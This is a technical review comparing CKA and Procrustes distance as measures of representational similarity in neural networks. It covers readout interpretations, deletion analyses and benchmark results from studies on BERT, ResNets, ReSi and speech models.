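Procrustes distance also has an exact interpretation in terms of readouts. The random sums of neurons in the optimal transport interpretation are readouts with random weights, and the rotation carries those weights from X to Y. The squared Procrustes distance is the average squared difference between the two readouts under the best rotation, where the same rotation is used for every choice of weights.

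CKA compares readouts that each network fits separately to a random target, whereas Procrustes distance compares one set of random weights before and after a rotation. The two measures therefore weight components differently. With random weights, a component's share of the output's variance is proportional to c. Weights fitted under CKA's penalty are already larger for stronger components, so the share is proportional to c².

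One choice of penalty in the framework also gives a measure close to Procrustes similarity. If G is the square root of the covariance matrix, the readout multiplies each component by √c. The normalised average agreement is then q, which is CKA computed on the square roots of the Gram matrices. This value is never more than 0.25 below Procrustes similarity.

| Penalty | Factor for a component of variance c | Measure |
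|---|---|---|
| Squared weights only | c/b | Linear CKA |
| Square root of the covariance matrix | √c | q, which bounds Procrustes similarity |
| Readout variance plus λ times squared weights | c/(c + λ) | GULP distance |
| Readout variance only | 1 | CCA |

CKA and Procrustes similarity both describe how well linear readouts agree, but under different penalties. CKA penalizes reading out weak components the most, CCA treats weak and strong components alike, and Procrustes similarity falls between the two.

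### Does a high Procrustes similarity imply a high CKA?

The bounds alone do not establish the pattern that Nathan Cloos and colleagues observed, in which high Procrustes similarity comes with high CKA. This is because a small Procrustes distance keeps D small, but CKA also depends on how large the readouts are. If the readouts are tiny, even a tiny difference between them can be a large disagreement relative to their size.

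This happens in the flat-spectrum example, where 10% of the variance of 1,000 equal components moves onto one of them. Procrustes similarity is 0.958, and D is only 0.10 on a scale that runs to 1.41. But because the variance is spread over so many components, the reference layer's readouts have a root-mean-square size of 0.032. The altered layer's readouts have a size of 0.105, nearly all of it from the outlier. The difference between the readouts is about three times as large as the reference readout, and CKA is 0.302.

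How often the pattern holds in practice has to be measured. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (Almudévar and Ortega, 2026) provides a large set of measurements. Usable information is the information that a restricted family of predictors can extract. The paper defines the similarity of two layers as the share of one layer's variance that a map from the other can explain, taking the lower of the two directions. If the maps are rotations with a single stretching factor, this share is P², the square of Procrustes similarity. The paper's fitted maps were only approximately rotations, so its scores closely approximate P².

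Among simple fully connected networks, CKA followed this score closely, with an R² of 0.937. This supports the observation for such networks and suggests that cases like the flat-spectrum example are rare among them. It is weaker evidence about rankings, because the pairs range from almost identical to very different, and the correlation over that range can be high even if CKA and the score order many similar-scoring pairs differently. Almudévar and Ortega left convolutional networks out of this comparison and did not test transformers, the architecture used in the language models whose middle layers often have a few dominant components.

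### Real tasks and the choice of targets

The assumption that target values are uncorrelated between inputs is strong. It means, for example, that a high target value for one photograph of a dog doesn't help predict the value for another. This holds for random labels but not for object categories. Real tasks usually assign similar values to similar inputs and depend on a small number of directions.

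For a single target, agreement depends on zᵀK_X K_Y z, which can be very different from the average. For example, if the reference layer has one component of variance 0.5 and five of 0.1, and the candidate keeps the top component but replaces the other five, CKA is 0.833 and Procrustes similarity is 0.5. If the target is the top component, the two readouts agree perfectly. If the target is one of the reference layer's five weak components, only the reference layer gives a readout of it.

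Harvey and colleagues also show that, for targets of length 1, the highest and lowest inner products between the readouts are the largest and smallest eigenvalues of ½(K_X K_Y + K_Y K_X), where K_X and K_Y are the scaled Gram matrices. The smallest eigenvalue can be negative. For example, two one-neuron layers with a correlation of 0.9 have a CKA of 0.81, but a target that correlates slightly positively with one neuron and slightly negatively with the other produces readouts with a correlation of −0.9. Both readouts are small, so such targets contribute little to the average.

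If we know something about the tasks, we can build it into the average through K_z, the matrix of average products zᵢzⱼ. The average inner product is then Tr(K_X K_z K_Y), and CKA is the case where K_z is the identity matrix. In their appendix, Harvey and colleagues sketch a version in which targets vary smoothly with the input. The choice of K_z can greatly change the result. In the flat-spectrum example, the normalised agreement rises from 0.302 to 1 if no target involves the outlier component, because the other 999 components keep their relative sizes.

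Procrustes distance d limits how much a linear readout can change between two layers, but the limit grows with the size of the readout's weights. If layers X and Y are both scaled to Frobenius norm 1 and weights w read a target out of X, the same weights applied to Y after the best rotation give an output that differs by at most d times the length of w. This bound is useful for tasks that need only small weights, but reading out a weak component takes large ones. For example, deleting a component with 1% of the variance gives a Procrustes distance of only 0.10, but a readout of length 1 from that component needs weights of length 10. The bound then allows an error of about 1, as large as the readout itself, and deleting the component does cause an error of that size.

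The size of the weights a readout needs also depends on details that don't affect what a network computes. Making n copies of a neuron lets a readout use weights 1/n as large on each copy, which cuts the sum of their squares by a factor of n. In a network with ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and leave positive inputs unchanged, multiplying a neuron's output by 10 and dividing its outgoing weights by 10 leaves the next layer's input the same. Both changes generally alter CKA and Procrustes similarity. Yamins and Nayebi use such changes to explain why networks that predict each other perfectly through a linear map can still have a wide range of scores on representational similarity analysis, a method related to CKA that also compares tables of similarities between inputs.

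Almudévar and Ortega tested whether similar layers support the same task. They stitched networks together, using a trained map to connect the early part of one to the later part of another, and compared the stitched network's accuracy with that of the second network alone. As the share of variance explained approached 1, so did the chance that the stitched network kept more than 95% of the original accuracy. But accuracy also held for many pairs of layers with low similarity. Two layers with a high score can therefore probably support the same task, but a low score is poor evidence that they can't.

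The result also depended on how detailed the task was. On CIFAR-100, the stitched networks nearly always retained more of their accuracy when sorting images into 20 broad categories than into all 100 classes. Both tests used the same activations, so CKA and Procrustes distance had the same values in each.

Classification readouts may need a different theory. Harvey and colleagues leave linear classifiers to future work. In preliminary experiments by Boix-Adserà and colleagues, GULP failed to predict differences between networks when logistic regression replaced linear regression. *Do Reasoning Models Enhance Embedding Models?* (2026) cites the readout interpretation of CKA but warns against treating the score as a direct measure of linear separability or of equivalence on a task.

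Networks whose readouts agree on the test inputs can still work differently inside. In *Decoding Alignment without Encoding Alignment*, Bertram, Dyballa and colleagues (2026) trained small convolutional networks to recognise handwritten digits, and gave half of them an extra training objective that pushed neurons to specialise in particular digits. Average CKA with the ordinary networks was 0.976 for both groups. A Procrustes fit to the ordinary networks explained 95.0% of the variance for the ordinary group and 94.1% for the specialised group, a difference that was not statistically significant. Accuracy on normal images was also about the same, but on heavily blurred images it was 31.8% for the ordinary networks and 28.2% for the specialised ones. Both scores ignore rotations, so they don't depend on how a layer divides information among its neurons, and they cover only the inputs in the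 activation matrices.

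## Sensitivity and specificity tests on BERT and ResNet

The results on linear readouts are averages over random targets, so they do not show which measure better tracks the differences in ability that researchers usually care about. Ding and colleagues began testing this directly in 2021. They collected networks, recorded how well each one did on real tasks, and checked whether larger distances between activations went with larger differences in performance.

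They borrowed two terms from statistical testing. A measure has sensitivity if it reacts to changes that alter what a network can do, and specificity if it ignores changes that do not. Their networks came in four sets, about 310 in all:

- 10 BERT-base models (12 layers of 768 neurons), pretrained from different random seeds
- 100 BERT-base models that all started from one pretrained model and differed only in the seed used for fine-tuning
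- 100 BERT-medium models (8 layers of 512 neurons), covering every combination of 10 pretraining seeds and 10 fine-tuning seeds
- 100 ResNet-14 image classifiers, trained from different seeds on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes

A seed fixes the random choices in training, such as the initial weights. Pretraining teaches BERT general patterns of language, and fine-tuning trains it on a particular task. Here the task was MNLI, in which a model classifies whether the first of two sentences implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. Ding and colleagues took the language models' activations from MNLI sentences and the image models' activations from CIFAR-10 test images. Their three main measures were 1 − CKA, the squared normalised Procrustes distance and PWCCA, a weighted form of CCA.

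### Changing the random seed

Networks that differ only in their random seed make highly correlated predictions on data like their training data. Ding and colleagues therefore expected a good measure to give a small distance between the same layer in two such networks. Two years earlier, Kornblith and colleagues had similarly argued for CKA partly because it could match corresponding layers across initializations.

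The reversal between BERT layers described earlier comes from this test. Measured by CKA, layer 7 differed more from a layer three away in the same model than from layer 7 of a model with a different seed. With Procrustes distance, the layer had to be four or five away before this was true, so CKA was the more specific measure.

This conclusion assumes that moving a few layers in depth matters more than changing the seed. Probes trained on the layers support this assumption, since their accuracy changed strongly with depth and only weakly with the seed. In a later test with fine-tuned models, however, the seed had a very large effect.

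### Deleting principal components

For the sensitivity test, Ding and colleagues deleted principal components from one layer of a pretrained BERT-base model, starting with the smallest. They trained a linear probe on what remained to see how much information the deletions had destroyed. The probe classified sentences from film reviews as positive or negative (the SST-2 task), so guessing gives an accuracy of 50%.

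They counted a deletion as detectable once the distance between the reduced layer and the original exceeded the average distance between networks with different seeds. Each measure had its own baseline, so the difference in scale between CKA and Procrustes distance did not matter. In BERT's last layer, the thresholds were:

| Measure | Components deleted | Components left (of 768) | Probe accuracy |
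|---|---|---|---|
| CKA | 97% | about 23 | fell from 80% to 63% |
| Procrustes distance | about 85% | about 115 | fell from 80% to 70% |

After a layer had lost more than half of its probe accuracy above chance, its CKA distance from the original was still no greater than that of a layer from another seed. Procrustes distance crossed its own between-seed threshold earlier, but only after the probe had lost a third of its accuracy above chance.

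The thresholds depend on specificity as well as sensitivity. A measure that changes little between seeds has a low baseline, which makes deletions easier to detect. CKA did better than Procrustes on the seed test but still needed more deletions to reach its threshold. It must therefore change very little when weak components are deleted, even compared with its modest change between seeds.

### Why CKA changes so little

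The earlier examples of deletion relied on a simple rule: Procrustes similarity to the original layer is the square root of the share of variance kept, and CKA is the square root of the share of squared variance kept. To derive it, let the layer X have n components with variances c₁ ≥ c₂ ≥ … ≥ cₙ, and let Xₖ be the same layer with only the k largest. The components that remain have the same patterns across the inputs in both matrices. The nonzero singular values of S = XᵀXₖ are therefore c₁ to cₖ, and their sum is the nuclear norm. Dividing it by the two Frobenius norms gives

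P = (c₁ + … + cₖ) / √((c₁ + … + cₙ)(c₁ + … + cₖ)) = √((c₁ + … + cₖ) / (c₁ + … + cₙ))

For CKA, every variance appears squared, and the same cancellation gives

CKA = √((c₁² + … + cₖ²) / (c₁² + … + cₙ²))

With equal variances, both scores equal √(k/n). The gap between them opens when the variances fall off.

To see how large the gap can become, suppose that the variances of 768 components fall off as 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on down to 1/768:

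| Components kept | Share deleted | Procrustes similarity | CKA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 384 | 50% | 0.951 | 0.9996 |
| 115 | 85% | 0.859 | 0.998 |
| 23 | 97% | 0.719 | 0.987 |
| 10 | 99% | 0.637 | 0.971 |
| 1 | 99.9% | 0.372 | 0.780 |

Keeping 23 components retains 52% of the variance but 97.5% of the squared variance. The weakest 653 components, those removed when 115 remain, hold 26% of the variance and less than 0.5% of the squared variance. In the real BERT layer, deleting about that many components lowered the probe's accuracy by 10 points.

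BERT's true spectrum will differ, but the example shows how demanding the test was for CKA. If the last layer had this spectrum, the Procrustes threshold would correspond to a similarity of about 0.86 between seeds, and the CKA threshold to about 0.987. For CKA to reach its threshold as early as Procrustes distance did, models with different seeds would need a CKA of 0.998.

The order of deletion matters too. In the same example, removing only the largest component lowers CKA more than Procrustes similarity (to 0.63 and 0.93, respectively). *Geometric Stability* (Raju, 2026) reports a similar experiment in which CKA fell to 0.27 after the leading component was removed. By the closed form, that component would have held about 93% of the layer's squared variance.

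Ding and colleagues therefore chose the kind of deletion to which CKA reacts least. The choice is defensible because the probe's accuracy fell, so the weak components held information about sentiment. But the test covers only the loss of weak components, and a measure could fail it while reacting strongly to other changes that matter.

### From two tests to a benchmark

Both tests rest on intuitions about which changes ought to matter. To replace the intuitions with measurements, Ding and colleagues devised a general procedure:

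1. Collect a set of representations that differ in some respect, such as seed or depth.
2. Score each one on some function f, such as the accuracy of a probe, and take the representation with the highest score as the reference A.
3. For every other representation B, compute the distance d(A, B) and the difference in function |f(A) − f(B)|.
4. Calculate the rank correlation between the distances and the differences in function.

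They reported two rank correlations. Spearman's correlation replaces the values in each list with their ranks and correlates the ranks. Kendall's compares how many pairs the two lists put in the same order with how many they put in opposite orders. Both equal 1 if the lists put everything in the same order and are near 0 if the lists are unrelated.

The reference is the representation with the highest accuracy, so the difference in function is how far each representation's accuracy falls below the reference's. A measure gets a high correlation if accuracy tends to decline as the measured distance from the reference grows.

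No measure should reach a correlation of 1, because a distance has to reflect every way in which two representations differ and f records only one. Ding and colleagues therefore looked for a measure that did consistently well over many different functions. These are their Spearman correlations:

| What varied | Function | Procrustes | CKA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seed and layer depth, BERT-base | QNLI probe | 0.862 | 0.876 |
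| Seed and layer depth, BERT-base | SST-2 probe | 0.890 | 0.905 |
| Seed and deleted components, BERT-base | SST-2 probe | 0.860 | 0.751 |
| Fine-tuning seed, BERT-base | HANS accuracy | 0.551 | 0.462 |
| Pretraining and fine-tuning seeds, BERT-medium | Antonymy stress test | 0.243 | 0.227 |
| Pretraining and fine-tuning seeds, BERT-medium | Numerical stress test | 0.071 | 0.122 |
| **Language average** | | 0.580 | 0.557 |
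| Seed and layer depth, ResNet-14 | CIFAR-100 probe | 0.485 | 0.507 |
| Seed and layer depth, ResNet-14 | SVHN probe | 0.363 | 0.372 |
| Seed, ResNet-14 | CIFAR-10C accuracy | 0.060 | 0.057 |
| **Vision average** | | 0.303 | 0.307 as published, 0.312 corrected |

Procrustes distance did clearly better than CKA on the tests of deleted components and fine-tuning seeds, and matched CKA or did slightly worse on layer depth. Its higher average on the language tests came entirely from deletion and fine-tuning. On the other four language tests, CKA averaged 0.53 and Procrustes distance 0.52.

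The correction to the vision average fixes an error in the published summary table. For CIFAR-10C, the appendix to Ding and colleagues' paper lists Spearman correlations of 0.060 for Procrustes distance and 0.057 for CKA, and Kendall correlations of 0.041 and 0.038, respectively. The summary table puts these four numbers in the wrong columns, so it lists CKA's Spearman correlation as 0.041. Using the correct value raises CKA's average over the three vision tests from 0.307 to 0.312.

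### Layer depth

For the language depth benchmark, Ding and colleagues used all 12 layers of the 10 pretrained BERT-base models, for a total of 120 representations. They trained one probe on SST-2 and another on QNLI, in which a model decides whether a sentence contains the answer to a question. For images, they used the 14 layers of five ResNet-14 networks, and trained one probe to classify CIFAR-100 images and another to recognize house numbers in the SVHN street photographs.

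On BERT, both measures had correlations close to 0.9, with CKA ahead by about 0.015 on each probe. This benchmark is the quantitative version of the seed test, and CKA again did better, but only slightly. In the seed test, the two measures appeared to differ substantially in how sensitive they were to depth relative to the seed. That difference hardly affects the ranking in the benchmark, probably because a large change in depth outweighs a change of seed by either measure.

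Which measure does better on the image networks depends on the rank correlation used. CKA has the higher Spearman correlation on both probes, but Procrustes distance has the higher Kendall correlation, at 0.376 against 0.359 on CIFAR-100 and 0.272 against 0.255 on SVHN. The two measures are best treated as tied on these networks. On each of the six language tests, the same measure has both the higher Spearman and the higher Kendall correlation.

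### Deleted components in several models

In the deletion benchmark, Ding and colleagues applied 14 levels of deletion to each of the 10 BERT-base models, from no components to 767 of the 768. This gave 140 representations for each layer. They used only layers 8 to 12, because probes on earlier layers did little better than chance, and averaged the correlations from these five layers.

Procrustes distance had the higher correlation in all five layers. Its lead was smallest in layer 10 (0.873 against 0.818) and largest in layer 12 (0.932 against 0.766). The result therefore does not depend on the last layer, where the thresholds of 97% and 85% were found.

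Sensitivity to deletion alone cannot explain the lead, because within one model both measures rank successive deletions from the full layer in the same order, even though CKA changes much less. Most of the ranking depends on how each measure combines the effects of deletion and seed, since 126 of the 139 comparisons with the reference involve one of the other nine models.

A simplified case shows how the measures can differ there. Suppose each component of the reference correlates with exactly one component of another model, and both components have the same variance. Deleting a weak component from the other model has two opposing effects on the score. It reduces the numerator by removing something the models shared, but it also reduces the denominator by removing some of the other model's variance.

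Deleting a component lowers Procrustes similarity if the component's correlation with its partner is more than half the average correlation of the remaining components, weighted by variance. It lowers CKA only if the squared correlation is more than half the average squared correlation, weighted by squared variance. The correlation must therefore exceed about 71% of the typical value to lower CKA, compared with 50% for Procrustes similarity. If the strong components correlate at 0.9 and a weak one at 0.5, deleting the weak one lowers Procrustes similarity but slightly raises CKA. The other model would then be closer to the reference by CKA, even if its probe had become less accurate.

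Whether this happened in BERT depends on how well the models' weak components matched, which the benchmark did not measure. Ding and colleagues attribute CKA's weakness to the largest singular values dominating it. This is the same argument, based on squared and fourth powers, that explains why the rankings reverse.

### Fine-tuning seeds and HANS

Unlike the deletion benchmark, in which the researchers damaged the representations, the fine-tuning benchmark used differences that arose in ordinary training. McCoy and colleagues had fine-tuned one pretrained BERT-base model on MNLI 100 times, changing only the seed. The resulting models performed about equally well on ordinary MNLI sentences but very differently on HANS, a dataset that exposes reliance on shared words.

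In each sentence pair in the HANS subset used here, the sentences share their words, but the first does not imply the second. For example, "the judge thanked the senator" does not imply "the senator thanked the judge". A model that treats shared words as a sign of implication gets such pairs wrong. Accuracy on these pairs ranged from 0 to nearly 60% across the 100 models.

Ding and colleagues compared the models one layer at a time and averaged the results over the 12 layers. Procrustes distance had a Spearman correlation of 0.551 with the differences in HANS accuracy, compared with 0.462 for CKA. The activations came from ordinary MNLI sentences, so differences in how the models represented ordinary inputs were correlated with differences in their accuracy on unusual ones.

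This finding also weakens the seed test. Changing the seed can alter behaviour a great deal, and a measure that reacts to the seed may be detecting that difference. Procrustes distance did worse on the seed test because of the same sensitivity that gave it a higher correlation on HANS. Ding and colleagues acknowledge that their initial intuition needed refining. The seed test changed the pretraining seed, whereas this one changed the fine-tuning seed, but the general rule that a good measure should ignore the seed does not hold.

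The average hides a large difference between layers:

| Layer of BERT-base | Procrustes | CKA |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.425 | 0.361 |
| 4 | 0.543 | 0.506 |
| 6 | 0.629 | 0.641 |
| 7 | 0.647 | 0.658 |
| 8 | 0.643 | 0.552 |
| 9 | 0.589 | 0.419 |
| 12 | 0.465 | 0.192 |

To test whether the gaps could be due to chance, Ding and colleagues drew 100 models at random with replacement, recalculated the correlations, and repeated this 2,000 times. The main text describes the differences between all pairs of measures as significant at most layers. But the appendix's 95% intervals for Procrustes distance's lead over CKA exclude zero only in layers 8 to 12, so the lead is well supported in those layers and uncertain in the first seven. The interval runs from 0.13 to 0.36 in layer 12 and from −0.05 to 0.08 in layer 7.

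One possible explanation is that fine-tuning concentrates the variance of the later layers in the few directions that separate MNLI's three answers. All 100 models are good at MNLI, so they would resemble each other in those directions. Their differences on HANS would lie in directions with less variance, to which CKA gives little weight. The benchmark results are consistent with this explanation but do not test it.

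### Tests on which every measure did poorly

The BERT-medium models differed in both pretraining and fine-tuning seeds. Their function was measured by their accuracy on two stress tests, altered versions of the MNLI task. The antonymy test uses words with opposite meanings, and the numerical test requires reasoning about quantities. No measure had an average correlation above 0.25 on either test.

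On the numerical test, the average correlation was 0.122 for CKA and 0.071 for Procrustes distance, but most of the individual correlations were not statistically significant. CKA had its highest correlations in layers 6 and 7, at 0.260 and 0.250, while Procrustes distance had its highest in layer 8, at 0.202. Both averages are so close to zero that the difference between them is weak evidence for preferring CKA.

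The results for images were weaker still. CIFAR-10C contains CIFAR-10 test images with 19 kinds of corruption, including noise, blur, fog and contrast changes. Ding and colleagues calculated a correlation across the 100 ResNets for each corruption and each of the 14 layers. Averaged over layers, the correlations for Procrustes distance ranged from 0.171 for one kind of noise to −0.225 for contrast. A negative value means that networks further from the most accurate one tended to be closer to it in accuracy. With 100 unrelated networks, a single rank correlation has a standard error of about 0.1 if the true value is zero, so averages of 0.060 and 0.057 are too close to distinguish the measures.

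Ding and colleagues suggest that accuracy may have varied too little across these models, whereas it varied widely on HANS, and that two combined sources of randomness may be harder to follow than one. Both explanations apply more to the language models than to the ResNets, which had only one training seed each. A small distance between two of these networks' activations on ordinary inputs barely predicted whether they would perform equally well on corrupted ones.

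### What the benchmark leaves out

Every function in the benchmark is an accuracy score, which hides differences in behaviour. Two classifiers that are each right 90% of the time may make the same mistakes or disagree on as many as 20% of the inputs. The benchmark assigns them a difference of zero either way, so a measure that correctly placed a pair that disagrees far apart would have a lower correlation with the benchmark. *ReSi* reduces this problem by also comparing the models' outputs, including the probabilities they give to each class.

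The depth and deletion tests are also limited because the probe replaces the rest of the network. It shows what a new linear classifier can extract from a layer, but the network's own later layers may use other information. The tests that use HANS, the stress tests and CIFAR-10C avoid this problem by scoring the whole model.

The researchers also have to pick the probe's task by hand, as Boix-Adserà and colleagues point out. Ding and colleagues argue against defining similarity as equal accuracy on a few tasks, because a few probes may miss important differences between representations. They note that models with similar probe accuracy often differ in accuracy on unfamiliar data. Their concern also applies to a benchmark that judges similarity measures by a few tasks.

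Ding and colleagues measure all the distances in a set of models from the most accurate one. They chose this reference because a model with low accuracy may be far from the accurate models and even further from other inaccurate ones that make different mistakes. We would not expect distance from such a model to rise steadily with the difference in accuracy.

Comparing each representation only with that of the most accurate model makes the test easier to interpret but leaves out most of the pairs. A set of 120 representations contains 7,140 pairs, and the benchmark uses 119 of them. The result could change if a different model had the highest accuracy. The test also doesn't check whether a measure correctly compares two mediocre models. *ReSi* instead correlates scores over all pairs of models, although many of these pairs share a model.

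The benchmark's 30,480 examples are far from independent because many come from the same trained models. The 120 representations in the depth test come from 10 trained models, and the 140 in each deletion set come from the same 10. Of the 26,740 vision examples, 26,600 reuse the same 100 ResNets for different layers and corruptions.

Ding and colleagues state that the ordinary p-values for these tests are invalid and that correct ones would be larger. They calculated intervals for the difference between measures only on HANS, where the fine-tuning seeds were independent. CKA's lead of 0.014 or 0.015 on depth has no error estimate and might disappear with ten other seeds. The deletion result is less likely to disappear because the gap is several times as large and has the same sign in all five layers, although all five come from the same models. The HANS models were all fine-tuned from one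 pretrained BERT, so the intervals do not account for the effect of starting from a different one.

The study covers two sizes of BERT and one small ResNet. A network with a different spectrum could give a different result on the deletion test, since the closed-form formula predicts a large gap between the measures when the variances fall off steeply and no gap when they are equal. Ding and colleagues released their activations, accuracy scores and code (*sim metric*) in a form that lets other researchers run the same tests on new measures. *How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity* (Balogh and Jelasity, 2024) applied the procedure to ResNet-18 and a small vision transformer and found inconsistent results for Procrustes distance.

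## Comparisons on other models, tasks and preprocessing choices

Procrustes distance's lead in the experiments by Ding and colleagues came from the tests involving deleted components and different fine-tuning seeds. *ReSi*, a benchmark published at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2025, covers 14 network architectures and seven datasets, and neither measure had a general advantage in its results.

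### How ReSi decides which models are similar

The true similarity of two networks is unknown, so the researchers built six tests for which they could justify an expected answer. They based that answer on the models' predictions in two tests, and on how they trained the models or where a layer sits in the network in the other four.

| Test | What differs | What a good measure should show |
|---|---|---|
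| Accuracy difference | Training seed only | Larger distances between models with more different accuracy |
| Output difference | Training seed only | Larger distances between models that give the classes more different probabilities |
| Label randomisation | Share of random labels in the training data | More similarity within a group of models than between groups |
| Shortcut affinity | How often an added cue gives away the right label in training | The same |
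| Augmentation | Strength of the noise or edits added to the training data | The same |
| Layer monotonicity | Depth of the layer within one model | Less similarity between layers that are further apart |

In the shortcut test, the cue was a coloured dot in an image, a special token in a sentence or an extra feature on a graph node. The researchers randomised the cue before they recorded activations, so a model that relied on it would process the inputs differently from one that did not. For augmentation, they added noise to images, swapped and deleted words, or removed links from graphs.

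Each group in these tests had five models. The researchers dropped groups that were not clearly separated by accuracy, since models with different training may still have learned much the same thing. This check is sensible but does not settle every case. In the graph version of label randomisation, each seed also produced different random labels, so the five models in the "fully random" group memorised five different labellings. The test nevertheless penalises a measure for placing them far apart.

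The vision experiments used three ResNets, two VGG networks (an older convolutional design) and two vision transformers on CIFAR-100 and a 100-class subset of ImageNet. The language experiments used BERT, ALBERT and the 1.7-billion-parameter SmolLM2 on the SST-2 and MNLI tasks, which Ding and colleagues had also used. Four graph neural networks classified nodes in two citation networks and a network of Flickr images. All tests except layer monotonicity used only the last hidden layer.

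The first two tests use the Spearman correlation over all 45 pairs of ten models as the score. The grouped tests use the area under the precision–recall curve, which equals 1 if every same-group pair is more similar than every different-group pair. With three groups of five models, 30 of the 105 pairs share a group, so a random measure would score about 0.29. The layer test uses the Spearman correlation between dissimilarity and the number of layers separating a pair.

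### Results test by test

Averaging the published results over datasets and architectures gives the following scores, where "P" is normalised Procrustes distance:

| Test | Graphs: CKA | Graphs: P | Language: CKA | Language: P | Vision: CKA | Vision: P |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy difference | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.28 | 0.20 | 0.11 | 0.13 |
| Output difference | 0.19 | 0.26 | 0.34 | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.31 |
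| Label randomisation | 0.62 | 0.54 | 0.81 | 0.84 | 0.78 | 0.72 |
| Shortcut affinity | 0.71 | 0.73 | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.97 | 0.98 |
| Augmentation | 0.80 | 0.73 | 0.64 | 0.60 | 0.71 | 0.66 |
| Layer monotonicity | 0.81 | 0.89 | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.80 | 0.75 |

(The language average for augmentation leaves out ALBERT on SST-2, because its groups did not differ in accuracy.)

CKA leads in nine of the 18 comparisons and Procrustes distance in the other nine. No gap is larger than about 0.08. Augmentation is the only test in which the same measure, CKA, leads in all three domains.

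On some individual models, the two measures differ much more than their averages do. On label randomisation, CKA separated the groups of ResNet-18 models on ImageNet perfectly, while Procrustes distance scored 0.72. With BERT on MNLI, Procrustes distance scored 0.90 and CKA 0.75. On augmentation, CKA scored 0.90 and Procrustes distance 0.71 for ResNet-18, but for the vision transformer ViT-B/32 on the same images, CKA scored 0.37 and Procrustes distance 0.74. The largest gap was in the layer test for GraphSAGE, a graph network, on one of the citation networks, where Procrustes distance scored 0.99 and CKA 0.46.

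Neither measure tracked accuracy differences well, except for the larger vision transformer on CIFAR-100, where the correlations were 0.90 for CKA and 0.88 for Procrustes distance. Nearly every other measure in the benchmark also did well there, which suggests that some of those ten models were very different from the rest. Without this case, the average correlations in vision fall to 0.05 for CKA and 0.07 for Procrustes distance. In all three domains, both measures correlated better on average with differences in output than with differences in accuracy.

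The shortcut affinity test barely distinguishes CKA from Procrustes distance on images, where both scored 1.00 in 11 of the 14 settings. It separates them better on language. With SmolLM2, CKA scored higher on SST-2 (0.87 to 0.66), but Procrustes distance scored slightly higher on MNLI (1.00 to 0.94).

The vision results on layer monotonicity need some caution because Procrustes distance and CKA were probably not computed on the same data. A convolutional layer has an activation for every channel at every position in the image. The researchers normally treated each channel at each position as a separate neuron. For measures that would have taken too long on such wide matrices, they treated positions as extra inputs instead and kept only a sample. Procrustes distance was probably one of these measures, since it took much longer than CKA on BERT but only about a twentieth as long on the ResNets.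 If so, CKA's lead on the ImageNet ResNets (an average of 0.89 against 0.62) may partly reflect the layout of the matrices.

*ReSi* also ranks its 24 measures by median placing. CKA comes first for language, eighth for vision and 11th for graphs, while normalised Procrustes distance comes seventh, sixth and tenth. The angular distance, which the benchmark includes as a separate measure, comes third for vision, three places above the normalised Procrustes distance. In theory these two distances always order pairs identically, so the difference presumably comes from numerical rounding. A gap of two or three places between CKA and Procrustes distance is therefore not very informative.

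These results do not contradict those of Ding and colleagues, because ReSi has no tests based on deleting weak components or on accuracy on unusual inputs. The benchmark shows that the advantage of Procrustes distance does not extend to most other ways of making networks differ.

### Scale and choice of token

ReSi also includes the raw Procrustes distance, and its dependence on scale changed several results. In the label randomisation test on BERT and SST-2, the raw distance scored 0.86, the normalised distance 0.49 and CKA 0.59. Models that had memorised random labels evidently differed from the others in the size of their activations, which does not affect the normalised distance or CKA.

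The Procrustes distance did worse in the layer test when it was not normalised for size. On ImageNet, the normalised distance and CKA both ordered the layers of ViT-B/32 perfectly, while the raw distance scored 0.71. Over all the vision models, the raw distance averaged 0.61 and the normalised distance 0.75. A study that reports "Procrustes" without specifying the version could therefore be using a measure that is either better or worse than CKA on the same models.

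The main results for BERT and ALBERT use the activations of one token per text, the one that the classifier reads. The researchers repeated the tests with activations averaged over all the tokens. On label randomisation for ALBERT and SST-2, CKA and Procrustes distance both scored 0.70 with the single token. With averaged tokens, CKA scored 0.72 and Procrustes distance scored 0.58.

### What each row stands for

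The choice of inputs can affect a comparison as much as the choice of measure. *A Better Metric Will Not Save You* (Khaous and Wisniewski, 2026) demonstrated this with speech, where models could be compared with an outside standard. Phoneticians can place vowels on a plane using the two lowest resonances of the vocal tract, which they measure from the recording without a neural network. The paper tested how well different representations of speech reproduced this arrangement in 15 languages. Each row of a matrix was the average of all instances of one vowel.

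CKA and Procrustes similarity ranked 27 representations in nearly the same order, with a rank correlation of 0.944. The representations included trained speech models, audio codecs, simple spectral features, untrained networks and an image model. Much of the agreement came from distinguishing trained networks from untrained ones, which is easy. Among the 16 trained and spectral representations, the correlation fell to 0.779, with a 95% interval from 0.609 to 0.918. CKA ranked a codec and a model trained on music higher than Procrustes similarity did, and a supervised speech model lower.

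By both measures, the pretrained models were closer to the vowel plane than the spectral features were. To compare the gaps, the researchers divided each by the difference between the score of untrained networks and that of a perfect match. The gap was 8.7% of this range for CKA and 6.7% for Procrustes similarity.

Changing the set of vowels had a larger effect on such gaps. The study used 28 English vowel categories. When the researchers drew five at random, the gap between a speech model and a spectral baseline differed by 0.146, on average, from one draw to another. The gap they were trying to measure was only 0.0545. The number of vowels hardly affected the average gap, so the differences came from which vowels were included. The researchers computed these figures with representational similarity analysis, their default measure, and did not repeat the experiment with CKA or Procrustes.

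The rankings give weaker support to the claim in the paper's title. For the 16 trained and spectral representations in English, rankings from two different draws of 14 vowels had a correlation of 0.838. Rankings by CKA and Procrustes on the same data had a correlation of 0.785, so changing the measure altered the order slightly more than changing the vowels did. With draws of five vowels, the correlation between draws fell to 0.313. The choice of categories therefore affects rankings more than the choice of measure does only when there are few categories, as in Spanish, which has five vowels.

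CKA also depends on whether each row is an average or a single item. *How much does the map of science depend on the embedding model?* (Treny Ortega, 2026) compared ten models that turn a scientific paper's title and abstract into a vector. When each row was the average of many papers from one discipline, CKA between models averaged 0.94. When each row was a single paper, with all papers from the same discipline, it averaged about 0.63. The models agree much more on how disciplines relate to one another than on how papers within a discipline do, so either number alone would give a misleading idea of how similar the models are.

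In the same study, Treny Ortega divided the papers into 130 groups by discipline and period, and within each group ranked the 45 pairs of models by similarity. The correlation between the CKA and Procrustes rankings averaged 0.891 across the groups. The CKA scores included a correction for small samples, and the Procrustes fit allowed rotation and a change of scale.

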